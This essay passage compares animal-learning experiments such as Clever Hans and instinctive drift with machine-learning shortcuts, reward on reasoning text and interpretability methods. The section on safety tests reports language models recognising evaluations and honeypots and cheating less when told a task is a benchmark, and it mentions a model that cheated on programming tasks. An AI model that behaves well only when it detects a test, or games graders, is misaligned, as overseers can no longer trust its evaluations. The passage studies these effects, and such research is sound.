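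Skinner's explanation fits these results badly. *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (Steele, 2019) describes one bird that spent over 90 per cent of the last two seconds before food with its head in the feeder. It did this for seven sessions, so accidental reward should have made the habit very strong, but it then switched abruptly to pecking the wall, which it had seldom done before. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the birds' hunger and evolutionary history determined which actions they produced, and that reward only selected among those actions.

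### Reasoning text that does nothing

Skinner's explanation fits the simplest kind of reinforcement learning better than it fits pigeons. When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many do, and the reward depends only on the final answer, this algorithm makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including any that contributed nothing.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Four attempts contain the phrase "let me double-check", four are correct, and the phrase has no effect on whether an attempt is correct. In about 49 per cent of such cases, the phrase will still, by chance, be more common among either the correct attempts or the wrong ones, and training will make it slightly more or less likely. Over thousands of problems, most of these accidents cancel out, so chance alone is a weak explanation for a lasting habit.

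A more plausible explanation is that the written reasoning used to help. A model may begin by reasoning its way to an answer and later learn to produce the answer directly. If nothing penalises length, training doesn't push the model to drop the old reasoning. Researchers saw signs of this in a model they had trained to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule. When they stopped it from writing any reasoning, its decisions were almost as accurate as before.

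Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that rewarding only final answers puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning can move away from ordinary language, whereas training on fixed examples of reasoning does. They also found that separate training runs developed different habits of language even when they started from the same model and used the same data, much as Skinner's birds developed different rituals.

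But strange text can still be useful. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who removed the unreadable parts of some models' reasoning and saw their performance fall considerably. They also note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek penalised one of its models for mixing languages, its reasoning became easier to read but its results got worse. A reader can't tell from the text alone which parts matter, so experimenters have to delete or change parts and see whether the answer changes.

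The idea of superstition therefore gives researchers a reason to run that test, but it doesn't predict the result. Skinner's own use of the idea is a warning, because he extended it from pigeons to card players and to bowlers who twist their arms after releasing the ball. Staddon later criticised him for extrapolating experimental results, rather than theoretical principles, to people.

### Raccoons, pigs and pretraining

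Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner's, trained animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* describes some of their failures.

Trainers taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. It let go of the coin reluctantly. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes, and dipped them into the box and pulled them out. The rubbing got worse even though rubbing earned no food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did it quickly at first, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and did not get enough to eat.

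Raccoons rub and wash their food in the wild, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands called the problem "instinctive drift", because learned behaviour drifted towards the species' natural way of getting food. Making the animals hungrier made the drift worse. The law of effect can't easily explain the drift, since the new behaviour delayed the reward.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report what looks like a similar effect in language models in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but they got worse faster and ended up behaving worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearly returning to how they behaved after pretraining. The initial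 drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Their explanation treats training as compression. Pretraining uses far more data than later training does, and they derive that a small disturbance changes how well a model fits each dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

dataset size × change in fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, a disturbance should damage the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which they call its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as compressing all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after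 another.

In another experiment, the researchers saved versions of a model at three points during later training. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than training in the other direction. This suggests that a model returns to earlier behavior more easily than it learns later behavior, but the earlier answers may have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss. A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), applies the idea to individual examples and argues that a model is most likely to revert when it trains on examples that differ greatly from its own predictions.

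The Brelands' raccoon and pigs got worse while their trainers were still rewarding the right behaviour, whereas Ji and colleagues' models got worse because the researchers trained them to do the opposite. A closer parallel to the animals would be a model that slipped back into its pretraining habits while the reward stayed the same, and lost reward as a result.

The old behaviour also comes from different sources, so instinctive drift is only a loose analogy. Raccoons and pigs evolved their ways of handling food, and the coins probably triggered this behaviour because the animals had learned to associate coins with food. A language model learns its early habits from text by gradient descent, and later training changes the same weights by the same method.

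The Brelands' broader conclusion applies better to reinforcement learning. They argued that an animal doesn't arrive in the laboratory as a blank slate, and that trainers need to know the tendencies it already has. A language model also has tendencies before developers start rewarding it, as Anthropic found when a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways.

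### Same rewards, but only one copy in control

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shocks by pressing a panel, but its partner's panel did nothing. The next day, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned this as well as dogs that had received none, but most of their partners did not. Seligman and Maier called this failure learned helplessness.

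In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) repeated the design with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward for choosing B and then A, and rarely for any other sequence. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Both copies then learned a new game with different symbols.

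The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 percentage points on a measure of early improvement. Both groups eventually did about equally well. Schulz then ran new pairs alongside copies that had no reward training, to find out whether having control had helped or lacking it had hurt.

| Comparison | Difference in improvement, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
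| Control against no control | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control against no reward training | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| No control against no reward training | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

Copies without control showed no sign of helplessness, since they learned about as fast as copies with no reward training, but control helped the other copies learn. By contrast, dogs with control learned normally, and those without it learned worse. In 2016, Maier and Seligman revised their theory to say that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn to overcome this passivity when they have control. Control also explains the difference in the revised theory, but the mechanism involves a stress response that language models don't have.

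Much of the benefit in the first experiment could have come from practice, because the copies with control gave the rewarded answer far more often. So Schulz wrote the answers in advance for a second experiment. Both copies in each pair trained on identical answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards consistently followed B and then A. That copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average. The design works better on language models than on the dogs because experimenters can't start with two identical animals or make two animals behave identically.

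Neither copy chose the answers in the second experiment, so "control" there means only that the rewards depended on the answers. Schulz leaves open whether any training that pushes a model consistently in one direction would give the same advantage. The models were also small, and the tasks were simple button games. If the effect holds in larger models, an unreliable grader could slow a model's later learning as well as its current training. Schulz suggests testing this in a real training run by assigning a growing share of the rewards at random.

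## Do networks take shortcuts as the horse Clever Hans did?

An animal can also earn its rewards in a way its trainer hasn't noticed. In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and Hans seemed able to read, do sums, tell the date and name musical notes. A commission of experts found no sign of trickery. Hans could also answer questions from other people, so secret signals from von Osten seemed unlikely.

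In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he solved the puzzle by separately varying whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner.

| Test | Condition | Number of tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | Questioner knew the number | 42 | 98% |
| Reading a number card | Questioner did not know it | 49 | 8% |
| Adding two numbers | Questioners knew the total | 31 | 94% |
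| Adding two numbers | Questioners did not know it | 31 | 10% |
| Tapping a number in large blinders | Hans saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Tapping a number in large blinders | Pfungst could not tell whether he did | 11 | 18% |
| Tapping a number in large blinders | Hans did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |

In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. The experiment with blinders was different because the questioner always knew the answer. Popular accounts sometimes merge the two experiments. For example, Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 89 and 6 per cent as the scores with and without a questioner who knew the answer.

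The blinders had to be large. With a smaller pair, Hans strained to see round the edge, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Von Osten counted such doubtful cases as ones where Hans hadn't seen the questioner, which would have raised the score for unseen questioners from 24 to about 53 per cent and made sight look much less important than it was.

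### Finding the cue

Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to see the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped about 0.3 seconds later. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn away from Hans and still get correct answers, although *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine learning research, repeats the common version in which Hans read facial expressions.

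Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans also began tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. These were interventions in the same sense as deliberate changes to a network's activity.

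Von Osten had done experiments too, and they misled him. He believed that Hans could hear questions he only thought, so he compared tests in which he had blocked the sound with tests in which he hadn't. Hans got 19 of 20 wrong with the sound blocked and all 28 right without the block. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans correctly answered some questions that he supposedly could not hear. Pfungst attributed the original results to autosuggestion, since von Osten expected Hans to fail whenever he had blocked the sound, and Hans was responding to von Osten.

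Success on a task doesn't show which cue the learner used. A control has to change one cue while keeping the others the same, but von Osten's control changed both the sound and his own behaviour.

### A tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of shortcut-taking that also involved horses. The study examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately.

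To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers traced its score for "horse" back through the model, dividing it at each step among the inputs that had contributed, until every pixel had a share and the shares added up to the score. The largest shares fell on the horse and rider for the deep network, but often on the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming the photograph's source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures were collected automatically from Flickr and that those of horses very often carried a copyright watermark.

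Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the cue by changing it, as Pfungst had done by moving his head. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The best-known Clever Hans in machine learning is therefore not a deep network, but the deep network also took a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue. The network used this padding as evidence of an aeroplane, and changing it strongly affected the output. The researchers missed this when they inspected the pixel shares by eye, and found it only with a program that grouped the results for thousands of pictures.

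### Hospitals and word overlap

A shortcut in medicine can be harder to see than a tag. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured how often a network gave a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. The network trained on both sources did so 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from those sources, but only 82 per cent of the time on X-rays from Indiana.

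About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. A rule that used only the hospital an X-ray came from would therefore have scored 86 per cent. Networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that networks could do this from, for example, a metal token on the scan. Held-out data from the same hospitals couldn't reveal the problem, because the token was just as useful there.

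In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found that language models took a shortcut when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, the second sentence usually did follow if all its words appeared in the first, and the models relied on this pattern. The researchers wrote a test called HANS, made up of sentence pairs that break the pattern. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

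BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84 per cent on the usual test. On HANS it accepted nearly all the valid inferences but rejected fewer than a fifth of the invalid ones, when guessing would have rejected half. In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that models with nearly the same score can use different rules to get it. They trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights for the task and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the usual test, but their scores on sentences that swapped subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

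### Why the easy cue wins

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their smallest example, a network learned to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved. A person would have used the shape, but a rule based on either shape or position fit the training data.

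They give two reasons why shortcuts are common. The data contain cues that make shortcuts possible, such as the grass that cows nearly always stand on. And a classifier has to learn only enough to tell the categories apart, so it can ignore most of a cow's defining features.

A unit with two weights shows how a network can come to rely more on a strong cue than on the intended one. Suppose every training picture of a horse contains a tag, which gives an input of 3, and the horse's shape, which gives an input of 1 because it is harder to detect. The unit must output 1 for a horse, and both weights start at 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the tag's weight grows three times as fast. Learning stops when the output reaches 1, with weights of 0.3 for the tag and 0.1 for the shape.

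| Picture | From the tag | From the shape | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with a tag | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Horse without a tag | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car with a tag | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The unit stops learning about the shape because it no longer makes any errors in training. Animals that already expect food after a light ignore an added tone for the same reason, and Geirhos and colleagues mention this effect as related to shortcut learning. One possible cure is to include some horses without a tag in the training pictures, because the errors on those pictures would raise the weight for shape.

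How easily a network learns a cue depends on its design, the data, the loss and the training method. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks always learn the easiest solution, but this explains little unless researchers can measure how easy a solution is before training. They accept that researchers can't yet do this in general. They advise researchers not to credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result, adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1894.

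### The tank detector

Many people first hear about shortcuts from a story about tanks. The military trains a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it does very well. Then somebody notices that the weather was different on the day the tanks were there, so the network could have used the weather to classify the photographs. In Fraser's (1998) version, there are 200 photographs and the tanks are under a cloudy sky. Fraser admits that the story might be apocryphal but says that this "doesn't really matter".

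The writer Gwern Branwen investigated the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. One possible origin is a talk in Los Angeles that the computer scientist Ed Fredkin recalled about half a century later. According to Fredkin, a speaker presented a network that could detect tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. In this version, the tanks were in the sun. Even if Fredkin remembered correctly, he only made a suggestion, and there is no record that anybody tested it.

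Whether the story is true matters because people cite it as evidence of what networks do. The X-ray study supports the same point with real patients and published numbers.

### Have larger models and broader data helped?

Some old shortcuts have largely disappeared. Today's language models easily identify who paid whom, and they were trained on far more sentences in which word order matters than BERT's training examples for the task contained. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger datasets alone would be enough to prevent shortcuts, because even very large ones have systematic biases.

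Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested models that learn from large collections without category labels and that other developers build on. One of them, PubMedCLIP, had learned from medical images and their captions. The researchers used it to build a detector for COVID-19 on X-rays, which was 88.6 per cent accurate when both classes counted equally. It made no mistakes on X-rays from one source, all without COVID-19, but in the second, more varied source it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 X-rays without the disease (40 per cent). With so few images, the exact error rate is uncertain. The errors seem to come from writing on the images, which accounted for much of the similarity that PubMedCLIP found between COVID-19 cases.

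They also tested general image models. For trucks, they pasted a logo onto every picture, so the logo no longer helped identify garbage trucks. For fish, they kept only pictures that included people and rebalanced the classes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Trucks, usual test | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, usual test | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
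| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The shortcuts came from what each model had to do in training. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and writing in a picture helps greatly with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to recognise that two altered crops came from the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to do so. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore blame the learning method more than the data. More pictures of the same kind would not remove a preference that the training task rewards. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text, its score with the logos rose from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent.

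Better data can even make performance worse. A simple detector of factory defects, which compared each picture with its nearest matches in the training set, missed 4 per cent of defects. It missed 26 per cent after a switch to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which removed fine-grained noise that the detector had relied on. Blurring the pictures beforehand solved most of the problem.

The 2024 paper presents these as the first such findings for models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found shortcuts in every detector it examined. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, no longer includes this claim. The results show that training on broad data doesn't prevent shortcuts, but neither version compares small and large models of the same kind, so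 we can't tell from them whether larger models take fewer.

### A person or a dataset

Hans relied on a questioner who knew the answer, watched his hoof and reacted at the right moment, so Hans could answer anything the questioner could. An image classifier that takes a shortcut relies on a coincidence in pictures collected beforehand, which stops helping when the pictures change. To remove the cue, Pfungst had to keep the questioner ignorant of the answer or out of sight, while Lapuschkin and colleagues had to edit the pictures.

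Hans also had no other way to find the answers. He got almost every one wrong without the questioner, whereas CLIP still recognised four in five trucks when the logos were useless. Networks often learn the intended features along with the shortcut, so asking how much a network depends on a cue is usually more useful than asking whether it has understood the task.

Language models in safety tests are closer to Hans, because the people who write a test know what they hope to see and can reveal it without meaning to. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. Their METR note, *Measuring alignment eval tells*, reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, meaning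 bait for bad behaviour.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have planted cues, as Pfungst did. Ivanov quotes a METR report on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in which the evaluators hid false labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often in tasks labelled as tests of dangerous hacking skills or as ones where refusing was the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer.

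peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a honeypot task, saying that it was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. The work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative.

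A larger OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), seems to contradict this. It found that telling models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for made a large one, improving results when the stated purpose was right and worsening them when it was wrong. The line that peralice added revealed not only that this was a test but also something about its purpose, which might explain why it worked. Having a questioner present wasn't enough for Hans either, since he had to see when that person was satisfied.

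Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Most people worry about the opposite, that models will behave well only while somebody is checking. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose, so some of the failures may have come from misunderstanding the test.

Other figures are harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says whether those choices became better or worse. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples,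 compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed them without writing it down.

Pfungst's controls showed that Hans could not do arithmetic. A model that recognises a safety test, by contrast, may be able to behave well, and evaluators want to know whether it still will when nothing reveals that it is being tested. One way to remove such cues is to build tests from real conversations and tasks, and OpenAI reports that many of its tests avoid the problem this way. This is harder for dangerous situations that rarely arise in ordinary use, because evaluators have to invent them, and invented situations are more likely to look fake.

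## Were statisticians right to distrust correlations inside networks?

Pfungst could have watched Hans for years without learning which cue the horse used, because the questioner's knowledge, voice and movements nearly always went together. Statisticians have warned about this problem since the nineteenth century. Two things may go together because one causes the other, because something else causes both, or by chance. Children with larger feet read better, for example, but only because they are older.

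Correlations are especially easy to find in a network because researchers can compare every unit's activity with any property of the input. If the statisticians' caution applies, some of these correlations will have no effect on what the network does.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to language models that refuse harmful requests. The table adds a medical version.

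| Level | A drug | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people who take it recover more often? | Does a pattern of activity go with refusing? |
| Intervention | If doctors gave it to people, would more recover? | If an experimenter changes the activity, does the model refuse more often? |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient, who took it and recovered, have recovered without it? | The model answered this harmful request. Would different activity have made it refuse? |

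Evidence from one level can't establish a claim at the next. People who take a drug may recover more often because they were healthier to begin with, so doctors run trials. Suppose a trial finds that 70 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 50 per cent without it. The drug might help 20 per cent of patients and harm nobody, or it might help 50 per cent and stop another 30 per cent from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the drug cured a particular patient.

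### What a probe finds

A probe measures the association between a model's internal activity and a set of labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how a researcher runs labelled sentences through a trained model, records the activity at one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels (such as whether each word is a noun or a verb) from that activity. The model's own weights stay fixed. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the probe can recover the labels from the activity, but not that the model uses them, because the model's output plays no part in training the probe.

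Suppose a toy network sorts messages to a shop into complaints and other messages. Unit A is 1 if a message mentions a refund, and unit B is 1 if it mentions something broken. In the shop's messages, the two always occur together. The network's output equals A, and B has a weight of 0.

| Message | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thank-you note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
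| Complaint, with A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint, with B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Probes detect both features with perfect accuracy, and a probe could even decode "broken" from unit A alone. More messages of the same kind wouldn't show which unit drives the output, because A and B never differ in them. The interventions in the last two rows show that only A does.

### Probes that learn nonsense

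A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags, then repeated the training with random tags. In this control task, a word such as "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. The figures are percentages of correct tags.

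| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have scored nearly as well by memorising. When the task was to find which word each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on nonsense than on real grammar. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags, but the second had a larger difference in accuracy between real and random tags.

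*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives the word the same tag everywhere, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. The paper proposes a different control, but Belinkov reports that later work found the two controls almost equivalent.

Neither control shows whether a model uses what a probe finds. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activity.

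### Removing information from BERT

If a model uses some information, removing it should make the model worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Erasing any directions could do damage, so they also erased the same number of random directions as a control.

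Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The words were visible in the input, which made this easier than BERT's usual task.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
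| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could find where phrases start and end, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers, because they removed it only from the final layer. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them meant erasing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's representation, and erasing that many at random hurt its predictions nearly as much.

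The researchers also report that probe accuracy did not show how much the model used a property, because the rank correlation between accuracy and the damage was close to zero. This finding is fragile because it depends on raw accuracy. The probe for names scored 93.5 per cent, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1, which is the baseline. If we subtract each probe's baseline from its accuracy, the rank correlation rises to about 0.77. Six properties are too few to settle the question, and the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can find information the model does not use.

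Some probes do find features that models use. Belinkov's review describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activity. The model then became better at matching verbs with their subjects. Belinkov recommends intervening on a model to test whether it uses a property.

### Copying activity between runs

Activation patching is a common intervention that copies activity from one run of a network into another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In a normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the experimenter saves the activity at every layer. In a second run, adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001.

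The third run keeps the noise. At one token and a few neighbouring layers, however, the experimenter overwrites the activity with the saved copy, and the later layers continue from there. The result is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

share recovered = (patched − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

If the patch raised the probability to 0.4, it would recover 0.399 / 0.922, or about 43 per cent. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information passes through the model.

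The map depends on the altered input. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the symbol or the content of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, so that it can trace each separately. A patch can also make the output unusable, so *Test, then Route* (2026) counts an answer as changed only if the two permitted answers together still have at least 30 per cent of the probability after the patch.

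Restoring an answer by patching one part of a network doesn't show that the part is necessary. If two parts carry the same information, patching either may restore the answer even though removing either may change nothing. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing in both directions, by copying normal activity into the altered run and altered activity into the normal one.

### A board inside a network

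One of the clearest cases of an intervention confirming what a probe had found comes from the game of Othello. Players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of moves, such as E3, and never the board or the rules.

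The trained model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It could not simply have memorised the games, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent after the researchers removed from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The model might have learned a long list of surface patterns, or a way to compute where the discs were.

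Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, little better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25 per cent of the time, so the probe's capacity alone could not explain the low error.

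The researchers then kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the model's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. Later layers could still use unedited activity and partly undid a single edit, so the researchers repeated it at each layer up to the last. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on a board with that square changed.

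| Edited position | Average errors if the edit had no effect | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible positions are the stricter test because no training game could have contained them. The model still predicted the moves the rules would allow, which is strong evidence that it used its representation of the board.

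The linear probes' failure was misleading. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well if they are trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black discs from white ones. A probe can therefore miss information because researchers described it in the wrong terms. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

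### Edits that wake a dormant unit

Interventions can mislead too. In the toy network, the rows in which A and B differ never occur in real messages. Suppose the network also has a third unit, C, and adds it to the output:

C = max(0, B − A)

output = A + C

C is 0 for every real message, so A still produces the output. But if an experimenter sets A to 0 in a complaint, C becomes 1 and the output stays at 1. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that A doesn't matter, because the edit turned on a unit that real messages never activate.

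In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily edits create unnatural activity. Suppose the activity of two units, plotted as a point, always stays within a distance of 1 from the origin. An edit that combines the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained models, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and all three pushed activity outside its natural range.

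This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that earlier findings are wrong. They also adjusted one method to keep its edits closer to natural activity, and the adjusted version was just as accurate in a model with 7 billion weights.

### Parts that seem to compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, another layer compensated. Deleting a part can therefore make it look less important than it is.

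Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is usually present before anyone deletes anything. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength, which they call the dose. A dose of 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal, and −1 reverses it. They measured how much other units then contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

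contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose a unit has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3. It contributes −2 in the normal model, 1 when the signal is removed, and 4 when the signal is reversed. The unit counteracts the signal by the same rule in all three cases, but a researcher who tried only deletion would see it switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, as if it had reacted to the damage.

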